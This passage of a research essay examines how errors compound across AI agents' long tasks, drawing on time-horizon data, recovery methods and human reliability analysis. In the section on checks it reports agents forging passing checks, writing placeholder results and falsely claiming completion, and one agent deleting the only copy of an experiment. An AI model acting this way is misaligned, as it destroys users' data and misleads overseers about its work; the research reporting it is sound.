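In early 2026, two analyses fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ). Here s sets the time scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026; not the Zhao who led the study of coding runs) reports that Fergus Hamilton estimated κ at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. If κ is 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. Ord then revised his view and concluded that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on".

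If that were so, an agent that got through the early part of a task would be less likely to fail in each later part, which is hard to reconcile with accumulating errors. But METR's curves compare different tasks, which can make them misleading. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 4 hours, and the agent's hazard stays constant within each task.

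| Length of task | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 50% | 92% | 71% |
| 1 hour | 25% | 84% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 71% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 50% | 25% |

If all tasks had the same constant hazard, success would fall from 55% at one hour to 30% at two hours. The average falls only to 38%, because by then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks. A curve fitted to the last column would show a declining hazard even though each task's hazard is constant. The cause is the mixture of easy and hard tasks, which also makes independent errors look dependent.

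Zhao proved a general version of this in November 2026. METR's curve has the form 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. If β is at most 1, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards gives exactly the same curve. Zhao then let the hazard change within tasks, with a shape w that works like κ but applies to each task instead of the average. All tasks share the same w and differ only in the size of the hazard. The curve can then arise from any w equal to or greater than β. For example, a curve with β = 0.8 is consistent with hazards that fall within tasks (w = 0.8), stay constant (w = 1) or rise (w = 2).

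More data of the same kind can't settle the question, because the three cases give identical curves. The curve can rule out a falling hazard if β is above 1, but it can never rule out a rising one. By Zhao's test, β is at most 1 exactly when the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, is almost exactly on that boundary.

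### What repeated runs add

Zhao showed that running the same task twice can separate the three cases. If a task has a constant hazard, two 30-minute runs carry the same total hazard as a one-hour run, so the agent is as likely to succeed in both runs as it is to succeed once on a task twice as long. In the invented example, the agent succeeds in both runs of a 30-minute task 25% of the time if the task is hard and 84% of the time if it is easy. The average is 55%, the same as its success rate in a single run at one hour. The two rates are equal for any mixture of tasks with constant hazards.

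If the hazard rises during a task, an agent that reaches the second half is more likely to fail there than it was in the first half. The chance that two runs of the task both succeed then equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task less than twice as long. If the hazard falls, the equivalent task is more than twice as long. For a Weibull hazard with shape parameter w, it is 2^(1/w) times as long, or about 1.4 times for w = 2 and 4 times for w = 0.5.

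Repeated runs in METR's data agree with each other too often for a falling hazard to be likely. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that 83% of the sets of runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. With constant hazards, it would be four times shorter.

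Zhao applied the two-run method to METR's two public releases of run data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval was entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. Many intervals for the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, were entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

| Data used | Rising hazard, first release | Rising hazard, second release |
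|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 models |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 models | 3 of 5 models |
| Only tasks on which METR had timed people | 3 of 5 models | 0 of 10 models |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | not possible | 0 of 6 models |

The second row matters because runs launched together may share a fault, such as an overloaded server. A shared fault makes the runs agree, which looks like a rising hazard. In the first release, the result still holds when Zhao compares only runs from different batches.

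The second release is less convincing. Nine of ten models show a rising hazard when Zhao combines all the tasks, but none does when he separates them by how METR obtained the human times. This is partly because smaller samples widen the intervals, but the estimates also moved towards a constant hazard. Across all the models, the median of 1/w went from 0.66 on the combined tasks to 0.78 on those with measured human times and 0.98 on those with estimated times. Zhao didn't identify the cause.

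The method is also valid only if short and long tasks have the same mix of difficulty and METR did not rerun tasks for reasons related to their outcomes. The data aren't enough to confirm either condition. Random error in the human times would probably have the opposite effect and hide a rising hazard.

Even firm evidence of a rising hazard would have two possible explanations. Zhao's model treats an hour-long task as if it were the first hour of a longer one. If that assumption holds, the agent becomes more likely to fail as it works, as it would if errors accumulated. If it doesn't, the hazard may rise only because a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. METR never observed the same task at two lengths, so its data can't be used to tell which explanation is correct.

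Zhao proposes cutting one task into versions of different lengths, with each shorter version forming the opening part of the longer ones, and running each version many times to measure the hazard. Planting errors in some of the runs would show how much of any rise in the hazard comes from the agent's own mistakes.

### METR's latest horizons

Horizons have grown quickly since Ord's analysis. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR warned that measurements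 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

An agent with a 16-hour horizon by definition fails half of the 16-hour tasks, so it can't be trusted with a day's work. The length of task it can complete 99% of the time depends on the shape of the curve. With a constant hazard, that length is 1/69 of the horizon, or about 14 minutes. With METR's type of curve and β at 0.8, it is about 3 minutes. METR's data include little direct evidence on such high success rates. Even the 80% horizon changed by about a factor of ten in an analysis by Jonas Moss, cited by Zhao, that allowed for differences in difficulty between tasks.

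## Ways to stop an error from spreading

A method for containing errors can make a first error less likely, make further errors less likely after it, or speed up detection. Faster detection gives the agent more chances to recover, which greatly improved a run's prospects in the three-state model.

### How often agents recover without help

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs. Of these, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, where agents work through the command line; 565 from SWE-bench, where they fix bugs in real software; and 102 from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Two annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake if the agent's decision was wrong given the evidence it had at the time and led away from any path to a solution.

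After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never acknowledged the mistake, according to language models that read their later reasoning. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually prompted them. When nothing had visibly broken, they noticed in only about one run in seven.

Agents were also far more likely to get a step wrong if they had got the previous one wrong. The last column of the table shows how strong this dependence is, where k is the error rate after a correct step.

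| Tasks | Wrong after a correct step | Wrong after a wrong step | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults | 3.0% | 40.4% | 0.39 |
| Command line | 5.3% | 58.1% | 0.56 |

These values probably overstate how much one error causes the next, because they pool easy and hard tasks and include inherited errors. The language models labeled 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new rather than inherited, but only 39% of those in the last third. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and detection "directional" because the samples are smaller, and their preprint still marks some of these analyses as pending.

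### Information from outside the model

When the 2023 models reviewed their own answers with no new information, they often made them worse. A test, a calculator, a search engine or a person can supply evidence that doesn't depend on the model's mistake. In CRITIC, a method that Gou and colleagues published in 2024, the model drafts an answer, checks it with a tool such as a search engine or code interpreter, and revises it using the result.

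This mainly shortens the time it takes to detect an error. It makes a first error less likely only if the agent checks a result before relying on it, and further errors less likely only if the agent then removes the wrong information.

Rahman and colleagues found signs of this effect. When agents fixed software faults, their reasoning overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. On command-line tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test reveals an error and a passing one confirms the repair. The two sets of tasks may also differ in how hard a mistake is to undo, so the comparison is only suggestive.

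*PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measurement because it tests the same method with and without outside information. The method prompts an agent to write a plan, compare the results with the plan, revise the plan from the first step that the results contradict, and check the final answer against the request. In one version, the agent judges for itself which requirements it has missed. In the other, the benchmark's grading program lists the missed requirements, for example "hotel price outside the requested range", but doesn't explain how to meet them. The table gives scores out of 100 for Claude Opus 4.6.

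| Tasks | Ordinary agent | PIVOT, agent judges itself | PIVOT, grader lists missed requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86.0 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| Shopping | 50.8 | 55.8 | 98.3 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 57.0 | 64.8 | 71.5 |

On the shopping tasks, the grader's list raised scores by more than 40 points. This is an upper bound, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a real user has no program that already contains the requirements for a correct answer. The gain was smaller on GAIA, where agents typically failed because they never found the evidence they needed, and telling an agent that its answer is wrong doesn't help it find a missing document.

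A check also detects only the errors it tests for. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent still passed the final check, so the benchmark counted the task as solved. Other agents wrote placeholder results or forged a passing check, most often on open-ended scientific tasks that had no automatic check.

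A person may notice errors that no test covers. But any feedback helps only if the agent uses it, and in most of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had evidence against their error and didn't act on it.

### A context without the mistake

A model can also check its work without reading the text that contains the mistake. In chain-of-verification, a 2023 method, the model drafts an answer and writes questions to check its facts. It then answers each question without seeing the draft and uses the answers to correct the draft. The method relies on the ability that the snowballing study measured.

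Chain-of-verification catches errors sooner and makes each check less dependent on the answer it tests. It doesn't help when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because the model may then make the same mistake in both the answer and the check.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to every step of a task. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate model call handled each move. Each call received only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current arrangement of the disks, without the rest of the history, and returned the next move and the new arrangement.

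At each move, the system asked the model for answers until one answer was k votes ahead of every other (this k is a number of votes, not the base error probability). Suppose each call is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that all wrong calls give the same answer, which is the worst case. The system then accepts the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The chance of completing N moves without an error is the chance of getting a single move right, raised to the power N. If one call in 1,000 is wrong and the system accepts the first answer (k = 1), it has practically no chance of making a million correct moves. The chance is 35% with k = 2 and 99.9% with k = 3. The actual system used GPT-4.1 mini with k = 3 and made every move correctly.

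The puzzle suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. The model could choose each move without the history because the arrangement of the disks contains all the necessary information. Each move has one right answer, so a program can count identical votes. The error rate per move didn't rise with the number of disks, and the team could measure it in advance because they knew the correct moves. They acknowledge that a conventional program could also solve the puzzle.

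The formula assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true here. The model attempted 10,000 sampled moves twice and got no move wrong both times. Some moves were harder than others, though, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were more likely to be wrong. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

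Voting makes errors more likely when a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Suppose a model reads a blurred $3.40 on an invoice as $8.40 in six attempts out of ten. Adding more votes then makes the system more likely to accept the wrong price.

Voting makes a first error less likely, and giving each call a separate context prevents self-conditioning because no call reads the earlier mistakes. Later calls can still inherit an error, however. If a wrong arrangement of disks wins the vote, every later call starts from it and has no history to check it against.

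### Returning to an earlier state

Once an error has been detected, the agent can go back to a point before it. Thought Rollback, a 2024 method, does this within a chain of reasoning. The model reviews its steps, returns to the point before the faulty one, and continues with a note about what went wrong. Going back is easy here because only text has changed.

PIVOT applies a similar idea to an agent's plan, keeping the steps that the evidence supports and rewriting the rest. In one comparison, repairing the plan scored 5.6 points higher than planning again from the start with the same diagnosis. But when Zhang and colleagues removed PIVOT's stages one at a time, the score fell by an average of 4.2 points without the stage that looks for the faulty step and 13.3 points without the final check. Most of PIVOT's gain therefore doesn't depend on finding where the plan went wrong. PIVOT works by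 adding prompts to a single run, so it doesn't restore any files.

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that restores both the context and the files. The system saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note on what it has learned, which the system adds to the restored context.

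Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering assignments, each with 5 to 12 ordered requirements. After each submission, a program reported the first requirement the agent had failed. GPT-5.4 solved 62.2% of the assignments when it carried on after a failure and 87.8% with AgentRewind. The table shows the results when they removed one part of the system at a time.

| What the agent gets when it goes back | Assignments solved |
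|---|---|
| Old context, old files and a note | 87.8% |
| Old files and a note, but the full current context | 65.9% |
| Old context and old files, but no note | 51.2% |
| Old context and a note, but the current files | 43.9% |

Without the note, the agent did worse than if it had never gone back. It had the same context and files and always chose the most likely next token, so it probably tended to repeat the same faulty plan, as Wang and colleagues expected restored agents to do.

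The agent did worst when the system restored the context but not the files, presumably because the context no longer matched the files. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that restores the files but leaves the agent's context alone, so the agent remembers its failed attempts. The variant in the table closest to this system had a solve rate only 3.7 points higher than carrying on, which suggests that discarded work also does harm by staying in the context.

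In one assignment, an agent running on GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and catalogue a set of files, six of which were deliberately malformed and had to stay unchanged. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the six files. One agent carried on and recreated the files, but not exactly. Another restarted from the beginning 26 times, which restored the original files but erased the finished repairs each time. Only the agent that returned to the point before it ran the catalogue program met all ten requirements.

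Zhuang and colleagues also started from 50 failed runs and gave two copies of the agent the same prompt to try something different. The copy that could only continue succeeded in 8% of cases, and the copy that could go back succeeded in 30%. The assignments favour going back, because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, AgentRewind raised success only from 78.7% to 83.1%, about four more tasks out of 89.

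Returning to an earlier state lowers the chance of further errors, because it removes the mistake from the context and the files. It doesn't make a first error less likely or speed up detection.

AgentRewind also restores only the files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo requests already sent to websites and other services. *L3M* (2026) describes another system that can rewind an agent. That system limits web requests in advance because it can't reverse them. If the agent with the invoice has already emailed the supplier to ask for a discount, restoring its notes won't recall the email. Unless its note mentions the email, the restored agent may send another.

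An ordinary desktop may have no checkpoint, so the agent has to undo its actions with the mouse and keyboard. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this. The researchers stopped successful runs partway and made the agent go off course, then gave it a few steps to return to the earlier state. To check the result, they replayed the rest of the successful run's actions, which should complete the task only if the agent had restored everything that mattered.

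Agents rarely returned to an earlier state unprompted. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model tested, did so in less than 1% of cases. When Bang and colleagues told agents to return and showed them the earlier screen, the success rate rose by about 18 percentage points on average. Agents may still be able to repair their errors unprompted, since they can often correct a mistake without returning to the exact state they left.

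Adding this kind of recovery to full task runs changed success rates little. They rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. These changes are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. An inexact return can also cause new errors. One agent had to select some text and align it to the right, but it skipped the selection and went straight to the alignment button because the cursor was already over it.

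### Finding the error in time

AgentRewind relies on an outside program to reveal that the work is failing. Without one, the agent or another model has to find the error. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to name the first mistake in finished runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on software faults, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored highest on command-line tasks, at 32.3%.

The models' guesses were often close to the mistake, and GPT-5.5's were within three steps of it in about half of the runs. That may be accurate enough for choosing where to restart. Bang and colleagues had EvoCUA-32B retry tasks it had failed, and it succeeded more often when it restarted partway through the failed run than when it started over, even when they chose the restart point at random. The advantage shrank as the number of retries grew.

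False alarms are a bigger obstacle. GPT-5.5 flagged 82.0% of the failed software runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 31.7% of the failures. The models could also read the whole run, including the consequences of each mistake, which a monitor couldn't do while the agent was still working. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake.

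They then used the labelled runs to train Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model, and report that it locates first mistakes better than the much larger models. To see whether this helps agents, they had Scout choose the best of several finished attempts at each task. The success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on BixBench, which tests a kind of task that Scout hadn't trained on.

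Scout lowers the chance that the user receives a failed attempt, but it doesn't change the error rates within any attempt or help an agent recover. If one attempt deletes someone's data, choosing a different attempt doesn't restore it. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could also warn an agent during a run, but leave that to later work. *CUADebug* (2026) reports that diagnosing a failed desktop run and using the diagnosis to guide a new attempt improved success, though its comparison doesn't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the rest of the method.

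An agent could also learn to notice errors itself. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 619 failed runs by six desktop agents and located the mistake behind each failure. The mistake became visible a median of 17 steps later. In one run, Kimi K3 had to repeat a user's usual order from a salad restaurant. It failed to open the order history at step 3, carried on, and falsely reported at step 43 that it had finished.

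Hu and colleagues then had agents take over these runs between 0 and 25 steps after the mistake, without telling them that anything was wrong. Each agent received the earlier steps as its own history, even if another agent had taken them. The agents missed most of the errors, and none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks in any of three attempts. Kimi K3 solved 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark, MyPCBench, from a clean start, but noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. Hu and colleagues included only mistakes that the original agent never undid, so these figures don't describe errors in general.

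One cause may be that the agents saw only the 20 most recent screenshots. Twenty-five steps after a mistake, they could no longer see the screenshot that would have revealed it, but the wrong entry was still in the file or database.

To teach recovery, Hu and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from failed runs with hints about the error. They kept only the continuations that completed the task, removed the hints, and trained the model on the results. After training, it detected 35.2% of the errors in runs it hadn't trained on, up from 19.9%.

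The model also did better from a clean start. The share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5% on MyPCBench, whose tasks Hu and colleagues had used to build the training runs, and from 24.1% to 34.9% on a separate benchmark, Odysseys. These gains could come from making fewer first errors, catching more of its own errors, or training on more completed tasks.

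## Do an agent's steps behave like high-dependence actions by one operator?

An operator who misreads a gauge and an agent that misreads an invoice both carry the wrong figure into their next steps. According to Boring of Idaho National Laboratory, a 2012 report by Whaley and colleagues is the source of the idea that operators stop carrying an error forward only when a significant break in events changes their mindset.

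Many failed agent runs fit this description. For instance, the coding agent that built a website in the wrong folder carried on until a command returned an error. It took every step with the same understanding of the situation. Its steps were also close together and served one goal, which Swain and Guttmann's guidelines treat as signs of high dependence.

An agent's step is also about the size of the subtasks inside one event, for which Swain and Guttmann wrote THERP's dependence equations. Analysts today usually estimate the probability of a whole "human failure event", a cluster of actions that fails to do one job, such as isolating a leaking steam generator. Boring points out that they apply the equations between these events. He suggests that an event might end where the dependence between subtasks ends. By that definition, all the steps of an agent that carries one context from start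 to finish belong to a single event.

### Eight pairs of actions by student operators

THERP's levels came from expert judgement, so a fair comparison needs measurements from people. Yang and Park used data from the Compact Nuclear Simulator, a simplified control room in which student operators followed a written procedure to raise a reactor from 2% to 50% of full power. Professional operators also used the simulator but rarely made errors. Between 12 and 16 students performed each of the eight pairs of actions in the table. The counts in the third column are calculated from the failure rates that Yang and Park published for the first action in each pair.

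| Procedure steps | Same display? | Failed the first | Failed both | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, then 8.4 | No | 4 | 2 | 0.53 |
| 4.1, then 9.2 | No | 4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4.4.1, then 4.4.2 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5.2, then 6.3.1 | No | 2 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 6.3.1, then 6.3.2 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 6.3.2, then 8.3 | No | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8.4, then 8.7.1 | No | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 8.4, then 9.2 | No | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |

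Some values of *a* don't match the counts exactly, because Yang and Park divided rates from different numbers of trials. For the pair 4.1 and 8.4, they divided 2/15 by 4/16.

Both pairs with complete dependence consist of neighbouring steps on the same display. When the students had to move to a different display, a was between 0.20 and 0.53. Yang and Park also fitted a regression to estimate the separate effect of each of six factors. Its p-values imply that it used more than 40 pairs, so the eight in the table are probably examples. Moving to a different display lowered a by 26 percentage points, and changing the type of task lowered it by 40. But it rose by 28 points when the two actions called for different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that such actions are often phases of one job, such as diagnosing a fault and then acting on the diagnosis. An agent that reads a price and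 then multiplies it is also carrying out two phases of one job.

The counts are too small to support strong conclusions. Two students failed step 6.3.2, and one of them later failed step 8.3. If that student had succeeded, a would have been 0 instead of 0.50. Every pair in the table includes at least one student who failed both actions. A pair without such a student would have scored 0, so the range from 0.20 to 1.00 may not describe typical pairs.

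The assumed base error probability, k, adds to the uncertainty. Yang and Park borrowed a value of 0.001, which makes a almost equal to the conditional error probability. That value looks far too low for students, a third of whom failed step 8.4. If k for that step were 0.33, the first pair in the table would have a = 0.30, though 0.33 is probably too high because earlier errors may have caused some of those failures. Even the estimate of 0.30 may be due to chance. A quarter of the students failed step 4.1, so if failures on the two steps were independent, 1.25 of the 15 students would be expected to fail both, and two did.

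Chance is a poorer explanation for steps 6.3.1 and 6.3.2. Two of the 15 students failed each step, and they were the same two. If the failures were independent, this match would occur about once in 105 times, though it is less surprising when dozens of pairs of steps are compared. The match doesn't show that the first error led to the second, because the two may have been the weakest students. Pooling people of different ability makes errors look dependent, just as pooling easy and hard tasks does for agents.

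### Agents on the same scale

The formula a = (P − k)/(1 − k) puts results from agents on the same scale, where k is the error rate after a clean history and P is the rate after an earlier error. Few studies report k. In *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced the coding agent, 9.5% of edits to a file never succeeded, and this rose to 42.8% after one failed edit. With these figures as k and P, a is 0.37, between moderate and high dependence.

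That value isn't reliable. The 9.5% figure can't serve as k because it is the chance that an edit and all its retries fail. The lower bound of 0.26 from the earlier discussion of tool use is safer.

Damage to the file could not explain the bound, because the agent's editor rejected any edit that introduced a major error, such as broken indentation, and left the file unchanged. Difficult code is still a possible explanation. If the first failure did cause the second, it was probably through the text of the failed attempt in the context. *SWE-agent* also reports that the odds of recovery kept falling with each failed edit, whereas THERP's estimate depends only on the latest failure. Either the effects of the failures accumulate or only the most difficult edits are left after several attempts.

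The value of 0.28 for Lee's unusual tool calls is based on taking his baseline of 18.1% as the rate after a usual call. If the baseline is instead the average over all calls, the rate after a usual call is about 14% and a is 0.26. Lee also compared calls within runs of roughly 24 pairs each, which tends to make such an estimate slightly too low.

The table compares these results with others that fit the formula. The third and fourth rows come from Rahman and colleagues, the fifth from von Recum and colleagues, the sixth from Yang, Lee and colleagues, and the last from Wu and colleagues. In the last row, the first action is solving a problem and the second is checking the solution. For that row, k is the chance of missing a planted error, and P is the chance of missing an error the model made itself.

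| First failure and what followed | k | P | a | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed file edit, then another | 22% | at least 43% | at least 0.26 | Difficult code may cause both; 2024 model |
| Unusual tool call, then another | 14% or 18% | 37% or 41% | 0.26 or 0.28 | An unusual call may be correct |
| Wrong step in software repair, then another | 3% | 40% | 0.39 | Mixes easy and hard tasks; includes inherited errors |
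| Wrong command-line step, then another | 5% | 58% | 0.56 | Mixes easy and hard tasks; includes inherited errors |
| Planted wrong step, then wrong answer | 4.0% | 4.7% | 0.007 | All the models could solve the problems |
| Planted unhelpful opening, then wrong answer | below 30% | at least 92% | 0.92 | Worst case; the planted text is unlike the model's own |
| Small model's own error, then a missed check | 0% to 17% | 22% to 92% | 0.22 to 0.91 | Natural errors may be harder to spot; up to 1.5 billion parameters |

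The four estimates from ordinary runs lie between 0.26 and 0.56, from above THERP's moderate level to slightly above its high level. They probably exaggerate how much one error causes another. In Rahman and colleagues' data, k is also affected by dependence, because a step that follows a correct step may still have an older error in its context.

In the experiments, dependence between steps ranges across almost the whole scale, so the kind of error seems to matter at least as much as having one actor take all the steps.

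The running-sum experiment by Sinha and colleagues has the cleanest design, but they show the error rates as curves, which indicate a direction but don't give a reliable value of a. For the three largest models without reasoning, k was close to zero, so a is nearly equal to the error rate after planted mistakes. For Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, a was about zero. The researchers varied the share of wrong answers in the whole history, so each share has its own a.

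### Time, place and procedure

Kichline and colleagues list five relationships through which one failure can affect the next: the same functions or systems, the same location, the same personnel, closeness in time, and shared procedures. An agent's steps usually have all five, but some of them work differently for an agent than for a person.

Time makes a person's actions less dependent on each other because memory and stress fade. Boring writes that stress builds up gradually after something goes wrong and takes time to subside after the cause has gone. An agent's wrong note can affect the very next step, and waiting doesn't help because the note stays in the context word for word until the software removes it. Its effect depends on whether the error and the evidence against it are still in the context. Dropping old turns therefore helped Gemma3 with its running sums, but it hid the evidence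 from the desktop agents in *CUA-Recovery*.

The students showed less dependence when they moved to another display. An agent reads all its material in one sequence, so two files are no further apart for it than two lines of one file. The place where its actions leave their results can still link them. Kichline and colleagues call this consequential dependency, in which the first failure changes the circumstances of the second. Zhuang and colleagues' agents had this problem when the system restored their context but not their files.

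Procedures lower the dependence between an operator's actions in a power plant because someone else has written and checked them. Agents often write their own plans, and those plans can contain the error. In 10 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a managing agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so every later step addressed the wrong question. An analyst could treat a plan like a plant procedure if a person wrote it and the agent rereads it as it works.

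Kichline and colleagues also describe resource-sharing dependency, in which two actions compete for limited staff, tools or water. For an agent, the limited resources are the context and the budget for the run. In the SWE-agent experiments, GPT-4 Turbo had $4 for each task. It submitted 93.0% of its successful solutions and 69.0% of all attempts before the money ran out. A failed edit uses money that later steps may need, even if it has no effect on what the model writes next.

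### Cues and the change of mindset

Under Kichline and colleagues' guidance, an analyst doesn't assess dependence between two failures if a relevant success came between them, because the success implies that the operator understood the situation again. A successful command is weak evidence that an agent understands its situation again. An agent with the wrong price could find the supplier's email address without learning anything about the price. Reopening the invoice and reading $3.40 would be a relevant success.

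New information helps a person only if it changes their mind, which is why Whaley and colleagues' criterion is a changed mindset rather than an alarm. In Magentic-One, one of the systems Wang and colleagues studied, the managing agent keeps a record of progress that can reveal a loop. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 41% of Magentic-One's failed runs, but the agents still didn't correct the underlying belief.

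A cue alone therefore doesn't justify a lower level of dependence. An analyst would need to know how often the particular agent changes course after such a cue.

### Stress and other shared conditions

A blurry set of scans or an overloaded server can affect many of an agent's steps in a row, even though a language model doesn't become tired or frightened between them. Context length can too, and by itself it lowered the accuracy of the smaller models that Sinha and colleagues tested. Similarly, in Boring's model, a worsening condition raises the chance of later errors even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

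In Boring's model, one error has no direct effect on the next. That doesn't hold for these language models, because the planted totals lowered their accuracy further at the same turn of the same task. No one can do this experiment on human operators, because their beliefs and stress change together.

### Who performs the second action

In human reliability analysis, a second person lowers dependence because they may see the situation differently. A new run of the same model with an empty context isn't conditioned on the first run's mistake, so in that respect it resembles a second person. But it has the same parameters, so it will tend to repeat any mistake the model is prone to.

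How much this matters depends on the task. A second run would have caught nearly every slip in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle, where errors were almost independent, but it would not have helped with the long base-7 multiplications that Liu and colleagues' smallest model never solved. Treating a second run as an independent check assumes that errors are nearly independent, as they were in the puzzle.

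A different model is a better candidate for an independent check, but it also needs different information. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that a verifier with the same information as the worker adds little. The Reviewer in Singh and Pawar's chain never saw the company filings, so it could not discover that a plausible figure was false.

### An operator whose memory can be edited

The clearest difference between an agent and an operator is that an agent's dependence on its earlier steps is partly a design choice. A program can delete a line from the agent's context, copy the whole context, or start again with an empty one, but no one can remove a single misreading from an operator's memory or have the operator repeat the same minute a hundred times. SWE-agent normally showed the model only the last five tool results in full, and solved 18.0% of 300 tasks. With the full history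 it solved 15.0%, a difference of only nine tasks.

The record of a run is also more complete than any account of an operator's thinking, although people can still misread it. Wang and colleagues found 25 runs with a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of them, the people who labelled the run could see every step but blamed an agent other than the manager, missing that software outside the agents had supplied the answer.

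Training makes an even larger difference. THERP applies the same five levels to every qualified operator, and operators change slowly. Turning on Qwen3's reasoning was enough to remove its self-conditioning. A value of *a* measured for one model in one setting is therefore weak evidence about the next version, or even about the same model in a different mode.

### Use in risk assessment

There doesn't seem to be a published study that rates an agent's steps on THERP's levels. Work that connects language models with human reliability analysis tends to use the models to study people. *KRAIL* (2024) describes a system in which a model estimates the base error probabilities of human tasks, which correspond to k, not a. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) has language-model agents play a team of operators, because established methods analyse a single operator and have no built-in way to represent team interaction.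 If one model plays every member of the team, the simulated colleagues may share mistakes that real ones wouldn't, so such a simulation needs a measure of the model's own dependence.

Human reliability analysis is part of probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the failure rates of a system's parts into the probability of an accident. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue that this method is insufficient for modern AI, because a neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates as a power grid does. Its decision rules are opaque, change with each release, and can cause failures no one had listed. Assessors using their adapted method therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The method covers pathways from a system's capabilities to harm in society, a much larger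 scale than the steps of one agent run.

This starting point leads away from THERP's method of combining the probabilities of single steps. But the objection applies most strongly to a model's internals. An agent's run divides into recorded steps, and an evaluator can count the errors at each step without knowing how the network works. Wisakanto and colleagues' point about change still applies in full, because a new release can make every earlier measurement obsolete.

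Dependence still matters when the bands are broad. Suppose two checks each miss an error 1% of the time. Both miss it in 1 case in 10,000 if they are independent, and in about 1 in 200 under high dependence, which is roughly 50 times as often.

An analyst with access to an agent can measure its dependence directly. The analyst collects real errors from past runs, copies the context and files from just after each error, and makes a second copy with the error corrected in both the context and the files. Running each copy many times gives P and k for the next step. It also gives them for a step ten or twenty steps later, which THERP's equations don't cover. Separate measurements for slips, misread documents and misunderstood instructions are worthwhile because the experiments on reasoning differed so much.

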